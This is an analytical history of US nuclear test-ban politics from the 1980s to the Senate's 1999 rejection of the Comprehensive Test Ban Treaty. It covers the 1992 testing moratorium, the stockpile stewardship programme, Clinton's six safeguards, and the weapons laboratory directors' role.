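Later experience mostly supports Bradbury and Garwin. By 2008, von Hippel writes, most people in the American nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that they understood the existing designs well enough to maintain them indefinitely without tests. Engineers had also given the primaries a larger margin against failure by adding fusion gas. But by then the laboratories had spent years on expensive computing and experiments that did not exist in 1978, so the laboratories' later success does not prove that Carter could have relied on inspection alone.

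### The campaign moves to Congress

The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban, which it considered contrary to American security then. Activists turned to Congress, which controlled the money for tests. Their movement had grown out of the campaign to freeze the production, testing and deployment of nuclear weapons, and a test ban gave them a more specific demand.

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) reports that two American groups took three months to collect more than a million signatures for a joint halt. Thousands of people travelled to the Nevada test site to protest, and many committed civil disobedience. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off funding for tests above one kiloton.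 It approved similar measures in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate blocked all three.

Gorbachev's first testing halt ended in 1987 without an American response. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material, and local public anger forced the Soviet government to close its main test site. It moved testing to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic but exploded only one more device, in October 1990.

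### A unanimous vote for testing, then a halt

On 25 September 1990, the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve the 1974 treaty on weapons tests and the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. The US and Soviet governments had long since promised to observe the treaties' limit, so the laboratories lost little. Negotiators had also strengthened the provisions for checking compliance.

The Senate attached a revised set of safeguards to its approval. Safeguard A now called for "effective and continuing" underground tests within existing treaty limits, instead of the "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of 1963. The safeguard on atmospheric testing kept President Ford's weaker wording. The Senate also split the old monitoring safeguard in two, one for detecting nuclear explosions and one for wider intelligence.

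The promise of continued tests was weaker than it looked. The resolution described the safeguards as "an important ingredient" in decisions about programmes and money, and made them subject to national interests and resources. It did not appropriate money for tests and could not stop a later Congress from withholding that money. A law suspended the tests two years and one week after the Senate's vote.

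The end of the Cold War changed the argument over testing. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to Soviet tests. The Soviet Union broke up soon afterwards, and Boris Yeltsin, who led the new Russian government, confirmed the halt and asked the United States to join it. President George H.W. Bush refused to consider a ban, and his administration had announced an ambitious series of new tests in 1991. Members of both parties in Congress responded to the Russian halt with a bill to stop American tests for a year. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had joined the protests in Nevada, was one of the bill's leaders in the House.

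The House passed the bill easily. In the Senate, its sponsors needed votes from members who were more cautious about defence. Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, led the effort with George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader. As a naval officer, Hatfield had visited Hiroshima a month after the bombing. They recruited James Exon of Nebraska, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee with more hawkish views, and changed the terms. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment contained these main provisions:

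- All American tests would stop for nine months.
- The government could then conduct up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996, to deal with specific problems of safety and reliability. Up to three of them could be joint tests with Britain, which had no test site of its own.
- A safety test had to involve adding a particular safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security.
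- Testing would end after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date.
- The government had to pursue negotiations for a complete ban.

The 15 tests were a narrow concession to the laboratories' main technical argument. They came to fewer than five a year over the three years or so that remained after the halt, compared with 14 tests in 1980. They could not support a normal programme of weapon design. The Navy's objections also ruled out the most obvious use for the safety tests. In 1993 President Clinton decided not to carry out any of the 15.

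The Senate adopted the amendment by 68 to 26, more than two-thirds of those voting. The vote does not show that a permanent treaty would have passed, since the amendment allowed some tests and would let testing resume if another country kept testing.

Bush attacked the measure and threatened a veto. Its sponsors had attached it to the fiscal year 1993 energy and water spending bill, which included important funding for his home state of Texas. A president cannot veto part of a bill, so Bush would have had to reject the money along with the halt. Congress also appeared to have enough votes to override him. He signed the bill reluctantly on 2 October 1992. The last American test had taken place the month before.

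Cortright, who writes partly to encourage a new campaign, gives much of the credit for the halt to years of protest and lobbying. The protests kept the issue before Congress and helped to produce the House votes of the 1980s, but those measures failed in the Senate while the Soviet Union still existed. By 1992 the Soviet Union, whose progress had worried the Joint Chiefs since 1963, was gone, and Russia had stopped testing. These changes probably did more to win over cautious senators than further campaigning could have.

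The laboratories had less influence over this decision than over Carter's treaty, because the halt's supporters needed only simple majorities in Congress and a bill that the president would find hard to veto.

The larger guarantees came after the halt. Congress created the stockpile stewardship programme in a defence law for fiscal year 1994 to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Von Hippel shows that spending on the weapons programme stopped falling only in 1995. By then Clinton was negotiating a permanent treaty, and he would need the laboratory directors' testimony to get it through the Senate.

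## What did the laboratories receive for accepting a complete ban in 1995?

The weapons laboratories received a research programme worth billions of dollars a year, the new machines their directors wanted, and President Clinton's decision to keep all three laboratories open. The directors also gained a yearly say in whether the United States should test again. In exchange, they agreed to try to maintain the country's warheads without nuclear tests, and Clinton announced that they had assured him they could.

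### The tests O'Leary refused

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's new energy secretary, to approve all 15 of the tests that the 1992 law still allowed: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary, a lawyer with no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by declining to sign until she had learned more. Von Hippel was one of four outsiders at the meeting to brief her.

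A Livermore official who presented some of the tests later recalled that the laboratories wanted to try a less sensitive explosive in Navy warheads, check every type of warhead in the stockpile, and develop designs that were easier to make and had more margin for error. They also hoped to fill gaps in basic physics and study the kinds of bomb that new nuclear powers might build. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, the retired Livermore expert, doubted the technical case for the tests because the laboratories did not seem to have a specific worry about any existing warhead.

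The other two outsiders gave political reasons for testing. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, thought Clinton would need the tests to win the laboratory directors' support for a treaty. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, wanted Britain to be able to test and argued that the United States might as well test too.

Drell proposed compensating the laboratories with tests, but they might also have accepted money. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, told O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could accept her position if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Von Hippel, who had opposed the tests, published this recollection 26 years later. Narath also had less to lose from a ban than the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, because their laboratories design the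 nuclear parts of warheads, which the tests were mainly for, while Sandia designs the electronic controls.

O'Leary decided against the tests. Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed her, but Clinton took her side and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. He said more tests could help the country prepare for a ban and make some improvements, but would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

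Clinton also promised that if another country tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested on 5 October and seven more times by July 1996, but the United States did not resume testing. Von Hippel, who had joined the White House science office that September, had urged his superiors not to carry out the threat.

### A minimum budget and a choice of machines

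When Congress created stockpile stewardship in 1993, it listed the skills the programme had to preserve. The Congressional Research Service quotes the list, which includes weapons design, manufacturing and the certification of warheads.

According to von Hippel, Robert Bell, who handled defence policy at the White House's National Security Council, made the budget office accept a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. Bell also insisted that the laboratories have great freedom in spending it. The physicist Richard Garwin told von Hippel that each director then named the investments his laboratory would need for him to support a test ban.

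Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, explains the reasoning behind stewardship in *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2001). Confidence in the warheads rested on the people who had designed and tested them, and it would fade as they retired and died, so the laboratories had to develop new tools while those veterans could still try them and judge the results. Hecker thought this could keep confidence acceptable, but that it would never return to its earlier level without nuclear tests.

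### How small a test would be useful?

A treaty could ban all nuclear explosions or allow very small ones. American negotiators had spent 18 months asking for an exception for hydronuclear tests, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. France wanted a higher limit, and Russia wanted a limit in the tens of tons.

In the spring of 1995 the laboratory directors, energy officials and military leaders met at the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American long-range nuclear forces. Hecker recalls that the laboratories thought they could do most of what they needed if tests were limited to one kiloton, and progressively less under lower limits. Most participants favoured a limit of a few hundred tons. Los Alamos thought hydronuclear tests were important because it had learned useful things about safety from similar experiments during the moratorium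 of 1958 to 1961, but Livermore valued them less.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who study defence questions, also advised the government. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) looked at what designers could learn from tests of each size. Garwin, who had told Carter in 1978 that the warheads could last without tests, was on the panel.

| Size of test | What it could show | JASON's judgement |
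|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds (hydronuclear) | Whether a warhead stays safe if its explosive goes off at one point by accident | No present or expected need; designers would have to alter the primary drastically |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before the fusion gas ignites | A partial and possibly misleading guide |
| About 500 tons | Whether the fusion gas ignites and begins to burn, from which designers can estimate the full yield | Useful, but only if tests continue indefinitely |
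| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a major repair to a faulty warhead works | Possibly necessary after a serious fault; the country could leave the treaty to do it |

The finding on 500-ton tests weakened the case for an exception more than any other. A few years of such tests would improve the theory and the computer codes, but they could not show whether a warhead rebuilt twenty years later would work. To find that out, the laboratories would have to test the rebuilt warheads, and a treaty that allowed this would no longer be a complete ban.

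JASON judged the existing warheads safe and reliable. It thought past faults had come mainly from incomplete design work, which designers had since corrected. It recommended simple ways to give the primaries more margin, such as adding fusion gas or replacing it more often, and ranked these above 500-ton tests. But it wanted the government to support a broad stewardship programme whether or not the treaty allowed small tests.

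Both sides of the testing debate questioned JASON's advice. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* complained that Drell had reached the opposite conclusion on a 1990 panel, had defended it as late as 1992, and had then changed his mind for unclear reasons. One difference is that the 1995 study assumed the country would design no new warheads, a policy President Bush announced in 1992. On the other side, Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, argued that JASON was not independent because Drell and many of its members had close ties to the Energy Department. He was reviewing JASON's earlier study of stewardship, for which the department had not asked JASON whether each project was essential or worth its cost.

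Senators also used the JASON study selectively. In early August they voted to keep $50 million for hydronuclear testing. The Congressional Record (1995) for 5 September mentions claims that JASON had supported some of the experiments. JASON had supported subcritical experiments but had found little value in hydronuclear ones.

### What the directors told Shalikashvili

That summer General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called in the three directors before he advised Clinton. Hecker recalls Shalikashvili asking whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing warheads safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not honestly say they did, but that he also could not promise the warheads would stay safe and reliable without tests. He believes Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had said it was essential.

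In the first week of August, two senior energy officials called Hecker to tell him that Clinton had chosen a zero-yield treaty and to ask for his support. He agreed that Los Alamos would do everything it could to make the policy work. But he asked them not to present him as an advocate of the treaty, because he considered the loss of testing a serious handicap for his laboratory.

Clinton (1995) announced the decision on 11 August in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*. He said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him "that we can meet the challenge" of maintaining the nuclear deterrent through stewardship. This was more confident than the answer Hecker remembers giving Shalikashvili, in which he pledged to try but left open the possibility of failure.

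Bell told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995) that all the agencies agreed the country would need no tests once stewardship was fully working, in about ten years. For the years before that, the Defense Department had wanted the treaty to permit tests of up to 500 tons if a fault forced the laboratories to rebuild an indispensable type of warhead. Clinton thought other countries were very unlikely to agree to this, so he promised instead that in such a case he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

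The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell denied this and said the recommendation had been unanimous. He had a reason to play down disagreement, but both accounts may be partly right. The Pentagon did not get its 500-ton exception, but it accepted the promise to withdraw as another way of dealing with the same danger.

### The six safeguards

Clinton made his support for the test ban treaty conditional on six safeguards and repeated them almost unchanged when he sent it to the Senate in 1997. The Department of Energy (2015) reprints them in its anniversary history of stockpile stewardship.

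| Clinton's safeguard | Counterpart in 1963 |
|---|---|
| Stockpile stewardship, with a broad range of experiments, to maintain high confidence in the warheads | Safeguard A, underground testing |
| Modern laboratories and programmes that attract and retain scientists | Safeguard B |
| A "basic capability" to resume forbidden tests if the United States leaves the treaty | Safeguard C |
| Research to improve monitoring of the treaty | Safeguard D |
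| Broad intelligence on nuclear weapons programmes worldwide | Safeguard D |
| Readiness to withdraw and test if officials can no longer certify a critical type of warhead | None |

Clinton promised laboratory programmes that would attract and keep scientists, a point from the Joint Chiefs' 1963 text that Kennedy had left out. O'Leary (1995) made the same commitment in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement*, on the day of his decision. Neither named a sum. On readiness, Clinton used the weaker language that President Ford had adopted for atmospheric tests in 1976, and he set no deadline.

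The sixth safeguard gave the directors influence. Previously a director certified a warhead once, when it entered the stockpile. Now the government would review the warheads every year. The secretaries of Defense and Energy would take advice from the directors, the head of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. If the secretaries no longer had high confidence in a warhead they considered critical, they would tell the president, who would consult Congress and be prepared to withdraw from the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause.

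Hecker credits Shalikashvili with the annual review. Hecker had warned officials that it would be very hard for a future director to tell the president that he had lost faith in a weapon. Shalikashvili's solution was to have the government ask every year, so that a director with bad news would not have to raise it unprompted. *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* (Physics Today, March 1997) also traces the review to misgivings among the Joint Chiefs.

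The directors had no power to order a test, and the president did not promise to follow their advice. Hecker expected the safeguard to be extremely difficult to use and regarded the decision as the end of testing. Still, a president who ignored a director's written warning would take a large political risk. By 2009 the two secretaries had reported 13 times that the warheads were safe and reliable without tests.

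### Why Livermore stayed open

With the Cold War over and no new warheads to design, some officials in the Clinton administration thought the country no longer needed Livermore as well as Los Alamos. In May 1994, Clinton ordered a review of federal laboratories meant to cut costs. But on 25 September 1995, in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, Clinton (1995) announced that "the continued vitality of all three" weapons laboratories would be essential to stewardship and called for stable funding with bipartisan support.

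According to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), O'Leary explained that the Defense Department "was not comfortable" without an independent review of Los Alamos's work and had asked for one, which Livermore would provide. Designers had once settled disputes with nuclear tests. Without tests, the best check available was a rival team with its own codes and experience.

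A University of California panel had advised keeping all three laboratories for about ten years, because the science of maintaining warheads without tests was still immature. The university ran Livermore, so its panel had a stake in the advice. Clinton's announcement did not include the ten-year limit.

### What the new machines do

Each laboratory received a major new facility. The Energy Department divided the way a warhead works into steps, and scientists would study each step with experiments and computer models. They would then combine the results in a simulation of the whole weapon and compare it with records of past tests.

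- Los Alamos built the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility. It takes X-ray pictures, from two angles, of a full-size mock primary as chemical explosives crush it. A substitute metal takes the place of the plutonium, so there is no nuclear explosion.
- Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a building the size of a stadium. Its 192 laser beams converge on a tiny pellet of frozen hydrogen fuel in order to make it fuse. Scientists use it to study the extreme heat and pressure in the later stages of a thermonuclear explosion.
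- Sandia built a complex for designing microelectronics and other small components.

The laboratories also needed much better computers. A new, undamaged warhead is roughly symmetrical, so designers could simulate it in two dimensions. An ageing warhead decays unevenly, so it has to be simulated in three. The Energy Department estimated that it needed computers about 10,000 times as powerful as the fastest of the day. Its first machine, at Sandia, linked 9,200 ordinary Intel processors, cost $46 million and performed a trillion calculations a second. The department planned to spend $940 million on supercomputers by 2002.

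At the Nevada site, scientists carried out subcritical experiments on plutonium. The experiments also kept staff in practice at many of the tasks needed to resume testing, which helped the government meet its safeguard on readiness.

### What stewardship cost

A week after signing the treaty in September 1996, Clinton authorised what AIP called a huge increase in funds. In 1997 the Energy Department expected stewardship to cost $40 billion over ten years. Congress went well beyond that plan, appropriating $68.9 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2008. This averaged about $5.3 billion a year, compared with Bell's minimum of $3.6 billion.

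The increase looks a little larger than it was because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and cover the Energy Department's whole weapons account, including production plants and work on warheads that the country would have needed under any policy. In fiscal year 2008 the three laboratories' share was $3.3 billion. But the growth was steady, averaging 5.2 per cent a year, and Congress gave slightly more than presidents asked for.

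Comparisons with Cold War spending depend on what they include. The department claimed that $4 billion a year was somewhat less than the country's average Cold War spending on producing nuclear arms. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based near Livermore, put inflation-adjusted spending on design, testing and manufacturing at $3.8 billion a year at the height of the Cold War, and noted that stewardship was approaching $5 billion. An article from the Arms Control Association blamed soaring costs on the choice of a simulation-based programme in 1995. It calculated that President George W. Bush's request for $6.6 billion would bring spending to almost double its level ten years earlier. Von Hippel criticised the programme's cost but thinks it would be unfair to blame stewardship for all the growth. He also blames poor management and perhaps the profit-seeking contractors that now run the laboratories.

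The National Ignition Facility's estimated construction cost was $1.1 billion in 1997, but in 2019 von Hippel put the project's cost at $3.5 billion.

### Did the warheads need all this?

The warheads would still need looking after once testing stopped, and JASON's support for stewardship is good evidence that this would take more than routine maintenance. The panel favoured a complete ban, so it had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Another of its studies concluded that simply rebuilding old warheads to their original designs would not be enough. Victor Reis, the Energy Department official who designed the stewardship programme, compared the task to keeping a Model A Ford running for ever when some of its parts were no longer available.

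Those who wanted to keep testing doubted that stewardship could replace it. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) records a hearing at which Senator Thad Cochran quoted unnamed senior laboratory and energy officials, one of whom said, "There is no guarantee that stockpile stewardship will work." Nearly all the officials would have preferred to delay the treaty until the programme was more mature.

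Schlesinger told the same hearing that the government had asked the laboratories the wrong question. It had asked how to preserve confidence in the warheads once testing ended, instead of how to get the most confidence, which would have meant regular tests. Hecker's recollections partly support him. Hecker says he repeatedly told officials and Congress that testing was the best way to keep the warheads reliable, so the government knew the answer to Schlesinger's question. But Shalikashvili had asked whether tests were indispensable, which was a lower standard.

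Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that the government was demanding more reliability than retaliation requires, much as some supporters of a ban had argued in the 1980s. This argument weakens the case for the most expensive work, but it would have persuaded few of the senators and generals whose support Clinton needed, because they did not want a less capable force.

The technical case is better for inspecting old warheads, replacing worn parts and adding fusion gas than for the National Ignition Facility. Those tasks dealt directly with known risks, whereas Kidder thought the facility would help mainly by giving scientists challenging research in physics similar to that of weapons.

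### Was it a payment for consent?

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called stewardship an expensive political payoff to laboratory scientists for accepting the treaty. Narath's remark to O'Leary and the way the directors chose their own facilities fit this description. So does Hecker's account, in which Reis argued that a government that wanted both a test ban and reliable bombs would have to pay for them, and took the directors to Congress and the White House budget office to make the case.

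Treating the National Ignition Facility, a laser, as part of the deal for a zero-yield ban also discouraged people from questioning its risks. Von Hippel sat on an Energy Department panel that considered whether the facility might help spread nuclear weapons. He told AIP that some members were worried about this but took no strong stand because they feared that opposing the facility might endanger the ban.

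Hecker explains his decision differently. He believed it would be wrong to tell the president that testing was essential if he did not think so, whatever the consequences for his laboratory. He also preferred a vigorous research programme to an occasional test, because he feared that a laboratory that did little more than test now and then would lose the able people it would need when something serious went wrong. He had an interest in describing his motives this way, because he had heard people say that he sold out. But the preference makes sense, since by 1995 nobody was likely to restore a full testing programme.

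The order of events also complicates the charge. Testing stopped in 1992, and the budget minimum and the stewardship law dated from 1993, two years before the directors gave their assurances. The laboratories were in a weak position in 1993 because Clinton and large Democratic majorities in Congress favoured a test ban. Their position improved when Clinton began to seek a permanent treaty and the Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. He then needed the votes of Republican senators, who would listen closely to the directors.

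Von Hippel complained in 1997 that stewardship was "not so much preserving the stockpile as preserving the weapons-designer community". Yet Congress had created the programme in 1993 to preserve the designers' skills, and JASON wanted work that would attract and retain them. The same spending could therefore both reward the designers and meet a technical need. The payoff explanation is more persuasive for the programme's size and choice of facilities than for its existence.

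The money also won only limited support for the treaty. Hecker accepted it without promoting it. In early 1998, after he had left office, the three directors then serving said they were "confident" that stewardship would let the country maintain its deterrent without tests. Their statement appeared in *Lab Directors affirm*, a sheet from the White House group campaigning for the treaty. The sheet quotes them endorsing the stewardship programme, which they were running, but not the treaty itself.

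William Happer, a Princeton physicist who had run energy research at the Department of Energy, predicted that Congress might pay for stewardship for a few years and then come to see it as an indulgence. Appropriations up to 2008 show that he was wrong about that period.

### Weapons research under a ban

Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues wrote *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (1995) for Greenpeace and the Western States Legal Foundation, a Californian group opposed to nuclear weapons. They objected that the laboratories were finding other ways to learn what they had once learned from explosions. In their view, this violated the spirit of a test ban, if not its letter, and conflicted with the nuclear powers' promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to negotiate towards disarmament. They expected that governments which had invested heavily in machines for this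 research would be less willing to give up their weapons.

Much of their evidence came from the government. In March 1995 a Pentagon official told a Senate subcommittee that the United States would maintain its ability to "design, fabricate, and certify new nuclear warheads should that prove necessary". Von Hippel, too, thought the laboratories would have a chance to develop workable variations of existing weapons. He said Clinton had not decided on new designs, which left officials arguing over whether to keep the option open.

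In practice, the United States was more restrained. Bell said in August 1995 that it had no plans for new types of weapon. Two years later Schlesinger complained that it could neither make nor certify new warheads, despite its stated policy. By 2019 the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent since the end of the Cold War, and no new designs had entered the stockpile. Some of that decline came before stewardship began, so it only partly answers the prediction about disarmament.

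The critics were right that stewardship made the ban less final. Clinton said in 1996 that the treaty would help stop nuclear powers "developing more advanced and more dangerous weapons", while his government paid to keep the skills for designing them. A country without nuclear weapons could reasonably see this as a way for the United States to keep its technical lead. But the ban still limited what designers could do with those skills, because they would have had trouble persuading the armed services to rely on a radically new weapon that they could not test.

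France gave its weapons scientists new machines and also a final series of tests, of the kind O'Leary had refused the American laboratories in 1993. On 10 August 1995, the day before Clinton's announcement, France appeared to accept a zero-yield treaty and said it did not intend to develop new types of warhead. But it insisted on carrying out up to eight tests in the Pacific first, and completed six. It was already working with Livermore on a large French fusion laser. Bell told reporters that the United States had offered to share its computer simulations so that France would not need to test, though a spokesman for President Jacques Chirac had denied any such offer. Chirac called his decision to test irrevocable.

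## Why did the guarantees fail to carry the treaty in 1999, and have later ones held?

In October 1999 the Senate accepted safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without objection, then rejected the treaty. Most of the treaty's opponents already wanted strong laboratories, good intelligence and readiness to test, and they could have these without ratifying it. The laboratories kept their programme after the vote. Later funding promises have been kept fairly well over a decade, but less well from year to year.

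### Two weeks to a vote

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it, and two years later the committee had still not acted on it. On 1 October 1999 senators agreed to bring the treaty straight to the floor and vote within about two weeks, according to Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a Heritage Foundation paper against ratification.

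The timetable allowed 14 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leader, which left almost no room for bargaining. Carl Levin of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, compared this with the Senate's handling of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Senators had put off that vote until after a presidential election, he said, and used the time to add conditions (Kerrey, Levin and colleagues, 1999, *Testimony of Senators Robert Kerrey (D-NE), Carl Levin (D-MI), Richard Shelby (R-AL)*).

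The treaty's supporters had helped bring this about. Clinton had been asking for a vote since 1998, and his secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had called for ratification "this session, now" a week before the agreement. Any senator could have blocked the timetable, but none did. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, said he had meant to object but reached the chamber too late.

Once Clinton admitted that he lacked the votes, Helms and other Republicans offered to call off the vote if Clinton asked in writing for the treaty's withdrawal and agreed that the Senate would not consider it again during his presidency. According to the Congressional Record for 8 October, Clinton refused, saying that Republicans wanted a letter to cover their own political decision. Helms answered that he would now oppose any delay.

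The Senate voted 48 to 51 on the treaty on 13 October, 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Four Republicans supported it. Byrd, who had wanted more time, voted "present".

### What the three directors said

The directors of the weapons laboratories testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October, six days before the vote. All three supported stockpile stewardship but attached conditions.

John Browne of Los Alamos was confident that a "fully supported and sustained" programme could maintain the warheads. But he warned in his prepared testimony, *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (Browne, 1999), that his confidence was falling each year. Budgets had been lower than planned, inspectors were finding more faults in the warheads, and the laboratories had taken on extra work, some of it without extra money. He did not yet know what evidence should lead a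 director to recommend a test. Scientists also did not know whether the warheads' plutonium cores would deteriorate slowly, leaving time to replace them, or fail within a short period, making many weapons unreliable at once.

Bruce Tarter of Livermore said stewardship had "an excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing". In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Tarter, 1999), he described a race to finish the new machines and computer programs while people who had conducted nuclear tests were still there to check them. Ageing warheads already needed more repair than planners had expected. Tarter also said the programme had every year received less money than requested. But the Congressional Research Service calculated that Congress gave slightly more than presidents requested over the years to 2008. Tarter may have meant the laboratories' own requests, or Congress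 may have made up for early shortfalls later.

Paul Robinson of Sandia had the most reservations. He had negotiated nuclear testing agreements with the Soviet Union, so he spoke about the treaty's terms as well as the warheads. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), he recalled that in 1995 the White House had asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" The White House then offered one provision after another to meet their concerns, and these became Clinton's six safeguards.

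Robinson considered the sixth safeguard, known in the debate as Safeguard F, by far the most important. Under it, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if a serious fault required a test. The directors had kept insisting that stewardship might not be ready in time to deal with such a fault. "Somewhat to our dismay", Robinson said, the White House agreed to the provision. His dismay suggests that some of the directors had hoped for permission to test rather than a better guarantee. The bargain still bound the directors, because the White House had met their objection.

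Robinson doubted that the government would keep its side of the bargain. After four years, none of the officials who had negotiated the safeguards was still in place, and budget officials now answered the laboratories' requests by saying that "everyone needs more money". He called the country's record of supporting safeguards "dismal" and said that spending on readiness for atmospheric tests had fallen by about half each year after the 1963 treaty took effect.

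That example is weaker than it sounds, because the Atomic Energy Commission had always planned to spend less once it had finished building, and the damaging cuts began only in 1969. Robinson was right that readiness decayed, but it took longer than he implied and happened after most people had stopped paying attention. That delay fits his larger worry about the presidents "two to four administrations from now", when the warheads would be older and their designers retired.

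He wanted the Senate to require regular reviews of all six safeguards, since only the sixth had such a requirement. He also wanted a commitment to the factories that make warhead parts, which the safeguards had left out.

The directors gave answers that both sides could use. Levin asked them whether they were "on board" if they could rely on the safeguards. Robinson said he would accept stewardship as a substitute for nuclear tests in certifying warheads. Tarter first replied that he could speak only about stewardship and that judging the treaty was the senators' job, but when Levin pressed him on stewardship, he said yes. Browne also said yes, provided that the government supplied sustained resources and kept the sixth safeguard. Later that day Levin told the Foreign Relations Committee that all three were on board with the treaty. But in the exchanges that Joseph Biden of Delaware read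 to the Senate, they had only accepted stewardship as a substitute for tests and had left the decision on the treaty to the politicians.

John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, relied on an earlier part of the same transcript, in which he had asked when the new tools would be ready. Browne and Tarter expected to be in the best position between 2005 and 2010, while Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years. Warner concluded that the country would have to rely on an unfinished programme for most of a decade. Biden replied that stewardship was already working, and cited a letter from Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director. Hecker wrote that since 1992 his laboratory had found several problems that it would once have settled with a nuclear test, and had resolved them through calculation, laboratory experiments and review by Livermore.

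After The New York Times reported that experts thought a ban could make the weapons less safe, the Energy Department published the *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors* (Robinson, Browne and Tarter, 1999). In it, the directors repeated that they were confident in a fully supported programme but that there could never be a guarantee. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, pointed out that the directors worked for the executive branch and said they had come "on board" only after much insistence.

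Biden noticed that trust in scientists tended to follow party lines. Republicans who believed engineers could shoot down incoming missiles did not believe they could maintain old warheads without tests, and many Democrats held the opposite views. His criticism of both parties was fair, and it suggests that few senators waited for the directors' evidence before making up their minds.

### Why agreement on the safeguards was not enough

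The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, used his one amendment to write the safeguards into the Senate's terms for ratification. Biden explained that Clinton's 1995 promises were only policy statements and could not bind a later president, but conditions of ratification would. Helms answered, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards," and the Senate adopted them by unanimous consent.

Helms gave up nothing by agreeing to the conditions, because they would take effect only if the treaty passed, and he intended to defeat it. He also didn't need the treaty to get what the safeguards promised, since Congress was already funding stewardship and the annual review of warheads had begun. As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their support in return for safeguards. Their chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that they backed ratification "with the safeguards package". But this time no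 Republican leader had said what they would accept in return for supporting the treaty, so the administration had no one to bargain with.

Senators also disagreed about how much the Chiefs' support meant. Warner thought that the serving officers had a difficult time because they wanted to support their commander in chief, and that all their endorsements depended on the right to withdraw. Levin said he had asked Shelton directly for his personal opinion, and Shelton had given it without reservation.

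The sixth safeguard, on withdrawing from the treaty, mattered most to the directors but did little to reassure opponents. Warner asked what would happen if the United States withdrew after ten years, when other countries had given up nuclear weapons because they trusted the treaty. Withdrawing, he added, would also tell the world that the United States doubted its own warheads. Spring argued that the United States virtually never leaves arms control treaties, even with good reason. His main example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States still observed even though the Soviet Union had broken it and then dissolved.

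President George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty in 2002, less than three years later, so Spring was wrong about what a determined president would do. But Bush withdrew to build something he wanted, while a president acting on the sixth safeguard would have to withdraw because of an embarrassing weakness. Spring's doubt is more persuasive in that case.

Opponents also wanted things that stewardship could not supply. Helms complained that only one of the nine types of warhead in the stockpile had every modern safety feature, and that engineers could not add some of the missing features without tests. He wanted the freedom to design new weapons, such as ones to destroy deeply buried targets. He also cited two older warheads, the W52 and W68, that the laboratories had tried to rebuild using simulations. When tested, both produced much less explosive force than experienced designers had predicted.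 These results were his side's best technical evidence, though the simulations predated the computers that stewardship was funding.

Verification was a separate problem. Richard Shelby of Alabama, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said the United States could not be confident of detecting small or well-hidden tests. An inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council, and the country under suspicion could keep American inspectors off the team. He also cited press reports of possible small nuclear tests at Russia's Arctic site. Intelligence officials were revising their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty, and would not finish until after the vote.

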